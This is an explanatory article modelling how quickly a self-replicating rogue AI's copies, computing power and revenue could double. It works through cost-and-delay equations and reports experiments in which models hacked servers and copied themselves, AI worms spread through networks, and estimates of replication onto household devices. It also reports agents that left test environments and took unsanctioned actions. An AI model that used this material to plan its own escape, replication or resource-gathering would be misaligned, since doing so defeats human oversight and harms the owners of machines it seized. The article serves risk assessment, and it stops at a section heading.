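# How fast a rogue AI's computing power and revenue could double

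## What the estimates measure

An AI system that can earn money can buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. If those copies also earn money, the growth compounds. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether an AI could sustain this loop without human funding. A narrower question is how quickly the system's computing power and income would double if the loop did run and nobody tried to stop it. The answer can be days, weeks or years, depending on the assumed costs, earnings and delays.

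A rogue AI here means a system that acts without authorisation and runs on computers no responsible person controls. It need not be malicious. It might have escaped from its developer, or someone might have started it and left it unsupervised, but the growth calculation is the same in both cases.

A copy is one running instance of the AI that can work independently of the others. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Large models usually run on chips called GPUs, and one of these, Nvidia's H100, serves as the unit of comparison. A copy's margin is what it earns per day minus what it costs to run per day. At break-even, expected earnings just cover the running cost, so the copy can keep running but has no money left over for a second one. A new copy's start-up cost is what the system must spend before that copy brings in its first income, and its income delay is the time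 between starting the copy and receiving that income. Even a copy with a high margin may multiply slowly if its customers take two months to pay.

### From "autonomous replication" to "self-sovereign agents"

In 2023 *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, named the loop autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself, and recognise when a plan is failing and try another.

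Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a developer's control off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, were leaked or stolen. Open-weight models have since strengthened the case for this choice, because anyone can download and run their files, and a rogue AI built on one would have no developer's control to escape.

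The researchers worried that a system able to multiply outside human control could run for years as thousands or millions of copies, and that even crude crimes would be serious at that scale. The systems they tested were far from able to do this. They built four agents (language models joined to software that lets them act on a computer) from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which they judged easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, assigned to research a particular student, researched a different person with the same name.

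Two years later, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested the ability in parts, with separate tests for obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping hold of the machines afterwards. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 families of task, or on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up copies that would stay running, and they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use. The Institute cautioned that a model that fails the separate tests probably cannot carry out the whole process, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the steps. Estimates of growth have the same weakness because they also combine separately measured parts.

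Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covered a later report in which the UK's AISI described fast increases in self-replication abilities. In May 2026, models in the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* copied themselves along a chain of machines in different parts of the world.

By then some of the attention had moved from copying to money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define their subject as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there:

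- Level 1, the tool-assisted agent, can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computers and payments. Stopping the process or withdrawing the credentials ends it.
- Level 2, the economically self-sustained agent, holds and spends its own funds and has reached break-even. It still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that one host can disable it however much money it has.
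- Level 3, the replication-persistent agent, sets up new instances of itself and hands over its keys, memory and instructions. It survives as a lineage, provided that new copies come online faster than anyone takes old ones down.
- Level 4, the fully self-sovereign agent, also revises its strategies, tools and code as conditions change, tests the revisions and puts them into use.

Self-funded growth compounds only if a system can both earn money (Level 2) and copy itself (Level 3), with enough income above break-even to pay for each new copy. A system could also reach Level 3 without Level 2 by taking over other people's machines, because it would pay no rent and so would not need to earn anything. The May 2026 experiments showed roughly this in a test setting. Growth through seized machines therefore needs a separate estimate from growth through purchased ones.

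Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Agents lose track of what they are doing over long jobs, and too few tests measure an agent's earnings and spending in the same trial. Qu and colleagues still think such agents are possible in the near term, because an agent could support itself with one narrow or intermittent line of work. This is a reasonable argument that a self-funding agent can exist, but it is much less informative about how fast one would multiply, because a niche that supports one agent may not support a thousand.

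### Doubling time, and what is doubling

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies and the number doubles every 30 days. The number then grows by about 2.3 percent a day and reaches about 4.6 million after a year. With a doubling time of 180 days, it would reach about 4,100 in the same period.

A doubling time describes growth only at the current rate, so it doesn't show whether growth will last long enough to reach large numbers. A population may double in its first month because cheap machines are plentiful, then need a year for a later doubling because it has already rented them all.

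People also use "growth" for four different things, which need not move together: copies, computing power, revenue and capability.

The number of copies of an AI and its total computing power can grow at different rates. If one copy needs eight H100s, eighty H100s can run ten copies. If a more efficient version of the software needs only four, the same eighty chips can run twenty, which doubles the number of copies without adding computing power. Computing power can also rise without adding copies, if the system uses its new chips to make each copy faster.

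Revenue can grow at a different rate from computing power and the number of copies. It doubles without any new chips if the copies find work at twice the pay, and it can stay flat while the number of copies doubles if the new ones merely undercut the old ones for the same jobs. Revenue funds expansion only if some is left after expenses. A system that takes in $1 million a month and spends all of it on inference has nothing left to fund growth.

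Capability is how hard a task a copy can finish, and how reliably. A thousand copies of a mediocre programmer make a larger workforce, but not a more capable programmer. Kinniment and colleagues list some of the ways more computing power can lead to more capability, including further training, better software around the model and, possibly, training a more advanced successor. Each is a separate project with its own costs and chance of failure. The growth estimates cover only copies, computing power and revenue, so they do not show how fast the AI improves, or whether it improves at all.

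A group of AI agents may become more capable as it grows, even if none of its members does. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents whose individual ability stays fixed but who can join forces to try to gain computing resources, with a chance of success that rises with the size of the population. Growth takes off above a critical number of agents. If the agents never collaborate, there is no critical number, and whether the population can grow depends only on individual ability. The threshold follows from an assumed link between numbers and success, so the model makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish how large it would be. An estimate that gives the same doubling time for ten copies and for ten million leaves out this effect, as well as the opposite one, in which copies get in each other's way.

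### What "unhindered" leaves out and what it keeps

Growth is unhindered when nobody deliberately shuts copies down. In Qu and colleagues' terms, a lineage persists as long as it adds copies faster than it loses them to takedowns. The unhindered case sets takedowns to zero and leaves everything else the same. Cloud providers don't close accounts on suspicion that the customer is an AI, police don't seize servers, and developers don't search for their missing models.

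The estimates assume that even an "unhindered" AI faces the same difficulties as an ordinary small business. It pays the market price for chips, and more if its own demand pushes the price up. Some of its attempts to win work fail, and the inference used on them still costs money. Clients pay late or not at all, other sellers, both human and AI, compete for the same jobs, and machines break down. These difficulties account for most of the difference between a doubling time of weeks and one of years.

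Identity checks are hard to classify. The estimate should include checks that every new customer must pass, which are ordinary obstacles, but not checks that a provider introduces to keep autonomous agents out, which are countermeasures. Qu and colleagues recommend such countermeasures, including human verification in sensitive settings and added costs for fully automated participants. If providers widely adopt them for all customers, they will count as ordinary obstacles a few years from now, and estimates made today will look too fast.

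Hardly anyone expects a rogue AI to multiply unopposed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that a replicating population would have no single off switch, but people could still shut down parts of it. Estimates of unhindered growth are useful because they indicate how much time people would have to act. A population that doubled every week would grow from one copy to more than two hundred during a two-month investigation, while one that doubled every two years would hardly grow at all. These estimates also leave out the rate at which copies would be shut down, which is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on decisions that no government or company has yet had to make.

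The unhindered rate is the fastest growth possible at a given level of ability, so an AI that became more capable along the way could exceed an estimate based on fixed ability.

### Where things stand in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, "rogue AI" became a headline phrase, used for several different kinds of event. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in (unauthorised access to someone else's system) and breaking out (leaving the environment meant to confine the AI) have both happened. Full escape, in which an AI would get clear of its developer altogether, is still hypothetical. So is insider infiltration, in which an AI would work against an organisation from a trusted position inside it, though Sourbut thinks both may be close.

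In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. According to Scientific American, the agent left its test environment while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark. Alan Woodward, an expert the magazine consulted, denied that the agent had really run amok. Scientific American also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a related problem in its own testing. During a cybersecurity challenge, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and, less often, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

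None of this amounts to a population that covers its own costs. A reply to *but have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why an agent can break out of its sandbox and still be far from escaping its developer. During a test, the model's commands run in the sandbox, but its weights are stored elsewhere, behind limits on how much data can leave, and are much harder to get out. An agent that leaves the sandbox without its weights still runs on its developer's chips, at its developer's expense, and the developer can shut it down. It is still a Level 1 agent on Qu and colleagues' scale.

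Software that humans launch on purpose has come closer to covering its own costs. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically a novelty cryptocurrency. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that a human starts once and that is then supposed to fund and copy itself. Its developers ran the code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server-rental market before full-scale live deployment.

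As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a rogue AI population that funds itself. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. A handful of copies covering their costs with small online jobs could probably go unnoticed, though a population renting tens of thousands of GPUs would be much harder to hide. Analysts can measure rental prices, success rates and earnings separately, but they have no observed growth curve to fit, so every doubling time for the whole loop is a projection.

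## A baseline calculation from costs, earnings and delays

With no growth curve to observe, the simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to assume what a copy earns, what it costs and how long its income takes to arrive, and then calculate the growth that follows. Qu and colleagues supply a starting point in their break-even condition for a self-funding agent:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

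R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value. On the cost side, C_inf is inference, C_tool is outside tools and paid services, C_cloud is rented computers and storage, C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency payments, and C_retry is the inference and tool use wasted on failed attempts. C_retry can be large, because an agent that succeeds at one job in five pays for five attempts to earn one payment.

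For a growth calculation, we can add the five costs into a single running cost of c dollars a day and write expected revenue as r dollars a day. The condition then becomes r ≥ c.

Copies that meet this condition can still multiply at different rates. A copy that costs $48 a day to run has $1 a day to put towards a new copy if it earns $49 a day, and $432 if it earns $480.

Epidemiologists deal with the same gap. A disease's reproductive number is the average number of new cases that each case causes. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains that this number describes how a disease spreads from one generation of cases to the next, but not how quickly. Calculating the speed also requires the generation interval, which is the time between a person's infection and that of the person who infected them. If each case causes two others, the outbreak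 could double in days or in years, depending on this interval. For a rogue AI, the missing information is the price of a new copy and the wait before it pays.

### The growth equation

Suppose there are N copies, each with a margin of r − c dollars a day. Together they bring in N(r − c) dollars a day after running costs. If it costs K dollars to start a new copy and the system reinvests everything, it can start N(r − c)/K new copies a day. The number of copies therefore grows at a rate of (r − c)/K per day, and a quantity that grows at a constant rate g doubles in ln 2/g days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. This gives

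doubling time = K ln 2 / (r − c)

Without the ln 2, the right-hand side is the payback time, the number of days a copy needs to earn back its start-up cost. Doubling takes 69 percent as long because new copies start earning before the original ones have paid for a full doubling.

That shortcut depends on the copies pooling their money. Qu and colleagues, who call K the replication budget, describe several financial arrangements, including one wallet shared by all the copies and a separate wallet for each. With separate wallets, each copy must save all of K itself, so doubling takes the full payback time, about 44 percent longer than with a shared one. The calculations below assume a shared wallet.

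They also need to allow for the income delay, L days. If a new copy brings in nothing for its first L days, the only copies that can fund growth today are those that were already running L days ago. In a population growing at rate g, the number of copies L days ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = ((r − c)/K) × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is still ln 2/g. The unknown g appears on both sides because growth partly holds itself back. The faster the population grows, the larger the share of its copies that are too new to have been paid, and the less money there is per copy for expansion.

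This is a standard equation in the mathematics of delayed feedback. Ohira and Ohira (2023), in *Transient Reviving Dynamics with an Exact Solution for Delay Differential Equations*, give its solution in terms of the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number that satisfies W(z) × e^W(z) = z. In the present notation, g = W((r − c)L/K)/L. A pocket calculator will also do. Multiplying both sides of the equation by L and writing x for gL turns it into

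x e^x = (r − c)L/K

and a few guesses are enough to find x.

The formula describes a population that is already large and growing steadily. A single copy starts more slowly. With a margin of $12 a day and a start-up cost of $672, it waits 14 days for its first income and then saves for 56 more, so the second copy appears on day 70. The equation below gives a doubling time of 48 days for a large population with the same figures.

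### Four worked cases

The inputs here are round numbers chosen for illustration; later sections look at actual rental prices and earnings. Each copy runs on one GPU. In the rented cases the GPU costs $2 an hour, so c is $48 a day. The start-up cost is 14 days' rent, $672, which keeps a new copy running until its first income arrives on day 14. In the bought cases the GPU costs $30,000, and power and hosting cost $8 a day. The income delay is again 14 days. (Strictly, a new copy on a bought GPU also needs $112 for power and hosting while it waits, which is too little to matter.)

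The figures for buying are reasonable. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, prices an eight-GPU server at about $275,000, or $34,000 per GPU, in a study of automated economies (Binder, 2026, *The AI Industrial Explosion*). An owner who also had to build the data centre would pay about $53,000 per GPU, including a share of the building, cooling and networking. Binder's server draws 12 kilowatts, so each GPU uses 36 kilowatt-hours a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $3.60, leaving $4.40 of the $8 for hosting.

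Take a rented copy that earns $60 a day. Its margin is 60 − 48 = $12, so (r − c)L/K is 12 × 14/672 = 0.25. The value of x for which x e^x = 0.25 is about 0.204. Dividing by the 14-day delay gives g = 0.0146, or growth of about 1.5 percent a day, and 0.693/0.0146 is about 48 days. The same steps for all four cases give:

| GPU | Earnings per day | Margin per day | (r − c)L/K | x = gL | Growth rate g per day | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with 14-day delay |
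|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | $60 | $12 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.0146 | 39 days | 48 days |
| Rented | $480 | $432 | 9 | 1.679 | 0.120 | 1.1 days | 5.8 days |
| Bought | $60 | $52 | 0.0243 | 0.0237 | 0.00169 | 400 days | 409 days |
| Bought | $480 | $472 | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.0131 | 44 days | 53 days |

The slowest doubling time is about 70 times as long as the fastest, although all the inputs are values that someone might find plausible.

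Buying GPUs gives a higher margin than renting them but much slower growth. A copy that earns $60 a day keeps more than four times as much if it owns its GPU than if it rents one, but each new copy costs about 45 times as much to start. At these prices, owning leads to faster growth only if a copy earns less than about $49 a day. A copy that earns $40 a day cannot afford to rent, but it could cover its costs on a GPU it already owned, and a population of such copies would double in about 660 days.

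Near break-even, small changes in price have very large effects on doubling time. Binder's model uses a rental price of $2.50 an hour instead of $2. At that price a copy costs $60 a day, so one that earns $60 has no margin and never multiplies, whereas at $2 the population would double in 48 days. Qu and colleagues cite a system with a reported running cost of about $1 an hour under some configurations. If such a system could still earn $60 a day, its margin would be $36, its start-up cost on the same 14-day rule would be $336, and its population would double in about 13 days. A forecaster who didn't know whether the hourly cost was $1 or $2.50 therefore couldn't tell whether the population would double in about two weeks or never.

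When a copy earns far more than it costs to run, the hourly cost has little effect on its profit. If a copy earns $480 a day, a running cost of $60 a day instead of $48 reduces its profit by less than 3 percent.

### Generation time and the income delay

The delay affects the two rented cases very differently. It adds nine days to the slow case, about a quarter of its doubling time. The fast case would double in about a day if income arrived immediately, but with the delay it takes more than five times as long.

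This is because a copy must wait for income to start and then save up the start-up cost of the next copy. At a margin of $12, a copy needs 56 days of income to pay for another, so the 14-day wait is a modest addition. At a margin of $432, it needs only about a day and a half of income, so nearly all the time is spent waiting. About 82 percent of copies are old enough to be earning in the slow rented case, compared with only 19 percent in the fast one, where most copies are less than two weeks old.

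Philosopher Toby Ord treats the general problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper about AI systems that improve their successors. Ord uses the term generation time for the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop, by analogy with population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. Doubling time combines the length of the loop with what each pass through it achieves:

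doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth per loop)

A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Ord therefore warns that you can't tell from the doubling time whether growth is fast because each pass is short or because each pass achieves a lot. If a pass can't take less than some minimum time, that minimum limits how explosive the growth can be, however much each pass achieves.

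Ord's subject is capability, and the copies in the present calculation do not get any smarter, but the point about the loop carries over. Raising a copy's earnings increases what each pass achieves, while the time clients take to pay sets a minimum length for the loop. Some variations on the rented cases show how this works:

- In the slow case, raising earnings from $60 to $72 a day cuts the doubling time from 48 days to 28. Halving the income delay to 7 days cuts it only to 43.
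- In the fast case, doubling earnings from $480 to $960 a day cuts the doubling time from 5.8 days to 4.5. Halving the income delay cuts it to 3.8.

A struggling population would gain most from better-paid work, and a prosperous one from faster payment. (The 7-day cases keep the start-up cost at $672. If a shorter wait also meant paying less rent in advance, halving the delay would help more.)

With a two-week delay, a doubling time of one day is practically impossible. The population would grow 16,384-fold before a new copy received its first payment, so only one copy in 16,384 would be earning. Each earning copy would need a margin of about $7.6 million a day, compared with $466 without the delay.

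The exact results depend slightly on when the system pays its rent. If it pays by the day instead of two weeks in advance, and has no other start-up costs, all its income goes on rent. That income comes from copies that were running 14 days ago, so the population grows by a factor of r/c every 14 days. This is the textbook relation between growth and generation time in an epidemic. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, uses it in the form R₀ = e^(rT), where R₀ is the reproductive number, r is the growth rate of the epidemic (not revenue) and T is the generation interval. If a copy earns $60 and costs $48, the ratio is 1.25 and the doubling time is 43 days instead of 48. If it earns $480, the ratio is 10 and the doubling time is 4.2 days instead of 5.8. Paying rent later shortens the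 doubling time somewhat but doesn't change its order of magnitude.

Binder's work allows a more demanding check of the one-line equation above. It uses data on what 398 US industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could expand if it reinvested all its output. With factories running around the clock and no delays, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months. If all equipment and buildings take an extra six months to come into use, the rate falls to 0.58. Putting 0.79 and a six-month delay into the equation gives 0.59. Some of this agreement is built in, because Binder, like the equation, treats a lag as a pure delay whose cost rises with the growth rate. Still, it suggests that reducing hundreds of different inputs to a single start-up cost loses little accuracy, at least where the same delay applies to all of them.

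By contrast, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that substantial delays in investment would reduce growth only slightly. The conclusions differ largely because the paper considers slower growth. It examines whether economic output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, and at 30 percent output would double in a little over two and a half years. A delay of a few months is small compared with that doubling time, just as two weeks is small compared with the 400 days of the slow bought case.

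### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that the system reinvests its whole margin. A rogue AI might instead keep reserves for bad weeks or send money elsewhere. Qu and colleagues, for example, describe a tax in which each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer who launched it. A profitable population could give away a lot of money without growing much more slowly. Reinvesting only half the margin would lengthen the doubling time from 5.8 days to 7.7 in the fast rented case, but from 48 days to 87 in the slow one.

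The calculation also treats equipment as permanent. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for the number of digital workers, like the one here, divides reinvested income by the cost of a worker, but it also subtracts a term for depreciation. Renters can ignore depreciation because the rent already covers it, but it matters a great deal for a buyer with thin margins. If a fifth of the GPUs wore out each year, the doubling time for a buyer would rise from 409 days to about 600 in the slow case, and from 53 days to 55 in the fast case.

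Constant earnings per copy are a stronger assumption, because they require the thousandth copy to find work as easily as the first, and at the same pay. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of an economy, by contrast, doubling the number of workers without adding other capital raises output by only about 62 percent. How far a rogue AI's earnings per copy would fall as it grew is one of the main questions for the later sensitivity analysis.

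Finally, the equation assumes an unlimited supply of GPUs at a fixed price. This is nearly true for a small population, since buying ten GPUs doesn't change their price, but another of Binder's examples shows why it fails at scale. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a robot that costs $30,000 and works day and night, replacing work paid at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. The formula without delay would turn that into a doubling time of 29 days. Yet Binder finds that an automated economy full of such robots would take about a year to double, because it would also have to build the factories, machinery and power supply behind them. A buyer can get the six-week payback by ordering from existing factories, but once buyers together want more robots than those factories can make, growth depends on how quickly the suppliers can expand.

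## Seized computers: servers and household devices

When an AI takes over other people's computers, the start-up cost and running cost in the growth equation drop out. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, put the attacker's cost for each extra machine at zero, because the machine's owner has already bought it and pays for its electricity. What remains is how long it takes to make a copy and how often the attempt works. If every copy makes one attempt every T hours, and a share p of attempts succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1 + p every T hours:

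doubling time = T / log₂(1 + p)

This is Ord's formula for a feedback loop, with T as the generation time.

Two groups published figures for T and p in 2026. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, measured them for servers with data-centre GPUs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied cheap household devices, and only this team expressed its estimate as a doubling time.

### Palisade's servers

The experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* targeted servers that were each set up with one easily exploited weakness and none of the defences a company would normally run. Palisade also supplied machines with suitable GPUs and named the target in the agent's instructions. A run counted as a success if it ended with a copy of an AI model answering requests on the new server.

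Some of the models copied themselves. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, run only on their developers' systems and could not transfer their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model doing the work | Model installed | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
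| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.6-27B in 11 of 59. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating growth, since a model that declined to spread would not become a rogue population.

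Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between models released nine months apart. Almost all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. These servers were easy to break into, and installing the software was the hard part. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 of its runs but moved the weights across in only 8. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs but usually failed to get the model working.

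The best evidence on copying speed is a chain of three copies that Qwen3.6-27B made across servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, which is within the range of 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade gives for its experiments in general.

Suppose 300 copies of Qwen3.6-27B each try to replicate once every 54 minutes, and a third of the attempts succeed. There are 400 copies after the first round, 533 after the second and 711 after the third. The population doubles after about 2.4 rounds, or a little over two hours. The success rate is based on only 48 runs and could plausibly be anything from 22 to 47 percent, which would put the doubling time between about 1.6 and 3.2 hours.

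Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its attempts, but the copies it made were of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19 percent of its own. Once those copies had to do the copying, the population would double in about three and a half hours. Using Opus 4.6's success rate instead would wrongly give about an hour.

Even the two-hour figure is generous, because a new copy could count as a success without going on to make another. Palisade also ran a stricter version in which each copy had to launch the next attempt itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and another Qwen model in 1 of 16, about 6 percent in each case. At that rate, a population would take about ten hours to double. Three successes are too few to give a reliable rate, but this version tests what sustained growth requires, which is that copies can make further copies.

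### The supply of targets

A population that doubled every two hours would grow from one copy to 4,096 in a day and to nearly 17 million in two days. Each copy would need a server with a suitable GPU and a weakness the AI could exploit. Palisade's agents did not have to find such servers themselves.

Palisade's researchers think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They note that few of the servers reachable from the internet have GPUs large enough for these models. Searching also slows doubling. If each attempt first required a week's search and one in three succeeded, the doubling time would be 17 days, and eliminating the 54-minute copying time would shorten it by only about two hours.

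Outside experts raised related doubts. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told a newspaper that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly". He expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

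Only part of this criticism applies to unhindered growth, which assumes that nobody notices a suspicious transfer and shuts the machine down. The AI would still face firewalls, limits on repeated attempts and up-to-date software, which Palisade's servers lacked. Palisade's success rates are therefore too high for real machines even if nobody notices the AI, though newer models would presumably do better than the ones Palisade tested.

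A larger test by Guan and colleagues gives some idea of how copies spread through a mixed network. They built 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine again had at least one weakness and no active defences. An agent using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU started from one machine and spread without human help for seven days. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

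The agent grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of roughly 38 hours, which is many times longer than Palisade's results imply. If it had doubled every two hours, it would have filled the whole network in about ten hours. Individual attempts to take control succeeded 44 percent of the time, no worse than Qwen3.6-27B's overall success rate, so the slower growth must be due mainly to how long each attempt took and how the copies worked together.

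The number of copies rose linearly at first, then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to take over. Exponential growth requires every new copy to speed up the making of further copies. That apparently didn't happen in this network, possibly because most of the machines had no GPU. In Guan and colleagues' design, a copy on such a machine sends its questions to a model running elsewhere, and in the main experiments all the copies shared one pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. A new copy on an office workstation therefore gave the AI access to more of the network but no additional computing power for planning attacks.

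If that explanation is right, the population's growth depends on how many GPUs it seizes, and the total number of infected machines predicts it poorly. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the agent set up a new working model in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

### A doubling time of days on household devices

Servers with GPUs are scarce, but there are millions of poorly protected televisions, cameras and other connected devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether an AI could run on these devices instead. They concluded that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves across them. The copies could not all be switched off from one central point, but their number might grow slowly, "with a doubling time of days".

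No one has observed a population growing at that rate. Zhou and Freeman based their conclusion on several experiments with different models, which press accounts sometimes conflate.

| Result | Model | Hardware | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | Machines from a small hobby board to a gaming PC | Measured |
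| 28 to 51 hours to get a model running | Qwen3.5-9B | Android TV boxes | Estimated |
| 0.39 tokens per second | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 TV boxes working together | Measured |
| Reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | GLM-5.2 | Cloud computers imitating Android devices | Measured |

The estimate of 28 to 51 hours is the main basis for a doubling time measured in days. It appears in 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the research. The researchers calculated it from the speed of real TV boxes and the amount of computation Qwen3.5-9B needed for the installation task, rather than timing a full installation on the boxes.

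If every installation succeeded and each copy started the next one immediately, the population would double every 28 to 51 hours, or 1.2 to 2.1 days. Failures would slow this down. Qwen3.5-9B completed the installation task 45 percent of the time when it started from nothing. Successive copies that inherited notes and files from earlier ones succeeded 61 to 84 percent of the time after six generations. The doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.4 days with a success rate of 84 percent, and 2.2 to 4 days with 45 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, likewise describes the number of infected devices as doubling every few days.

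This calculation covers only installation time. It leaves out the time needed to find and take control of new devices and to transfer several gigabytes of weights over a home internet connection. It also assumes that installing a model on a group of boxes takes about as long as installing it on one.

That assumption matters because a single box can't hold a useful model. The TV boxes in the experiment cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to split the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model across several boxes, each passing its result to the next. If a copy had to spend 28 to 51 hours on each of 15 boxes in turn, making a new copy would take two and a half to four and a half weeks. This is probably too pessimistic, since a method that worked on the first box should work on 14 more of the same kind. The smaller Qwen model would also need fewer boxes. But the doubling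 time stays in days only if the AI can reuse most of its work from one box to the next.

Models small enough to run on a single cheap device are much less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and let it control three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. One household trial proves little, but being able to run a model on a device clearly does not guarantee useful work from it.

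### Two million devices and forty H100s

Suppose the growth did happen. Zhou and Freeman's example, as 爱范儿 reports it, starts from Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) that had more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, two million devices could run

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

A rogue AI that started with one copy would need about 17 doublings to reach 133,000 copies. If each doubling took three days, that would take 51 days.

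Yet the researchers estimate that all two million devices together have the computing power of about 40 H100s. Renting the same amount would cost $80 an hour at the baseline calculation's price of $2 an hour per H100. The devices would have cost their owners about $110 million, while 40 H100s cost about $1.2 million at the baseline price of $30,000 each.

The speed measurement gives a rough check on this conversion. If every copy produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, 133,000 copies would together produce about 52,000 per second. For 40 H100s to match that, each would have to produce 1,300 tokens per second, a believable speed for a data-centre chip handling many requests at once. The conversion rate would vary with the model and the software, but even if the estimate were five times too low, the botnet would have the power of only 200 H100s.

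Each copy has about 1/3,300 of an H100's computing power. It generates 0.39 tokens a second, so it would need around 17 minutes to write a 300-word reply. At the rental price of an H100, each copy's computing power is worth about 1.4 cents a day. If the population could somehow sell all its computing power at that price, it would take in $1,920 a day, less than the start-up cost of three rented copies in the baseline calculation.

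Computing power doubles whenever the number of identical devices doubles, but a population that starts with 15 TV boxes has so little computing power that 17 doublings bring it only to the equivalent of 40 H100s. Palisade's Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s per copy, so it would use 40 H100s at 20 copies, which takes between four and five doublings from a single copy.

The number of seized household devices would need to double about eight more times, to 500 million, to equal 10,000 H100s. Forecasting 25 doublings in 75 days from a three-day doubling time would assume a botnet 250 times the size of Kimwolf.

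A botnet of 133,000 copies could still do harm, because hijacked devices can cause damage without much computing power, for example by flooding a website with traffic. Copies spread over millions of homes would also be hard to remove. But a botnet would be a poor way to acquire the computing power to run large models or train better ones.

### The dispute over Anthropic's tests

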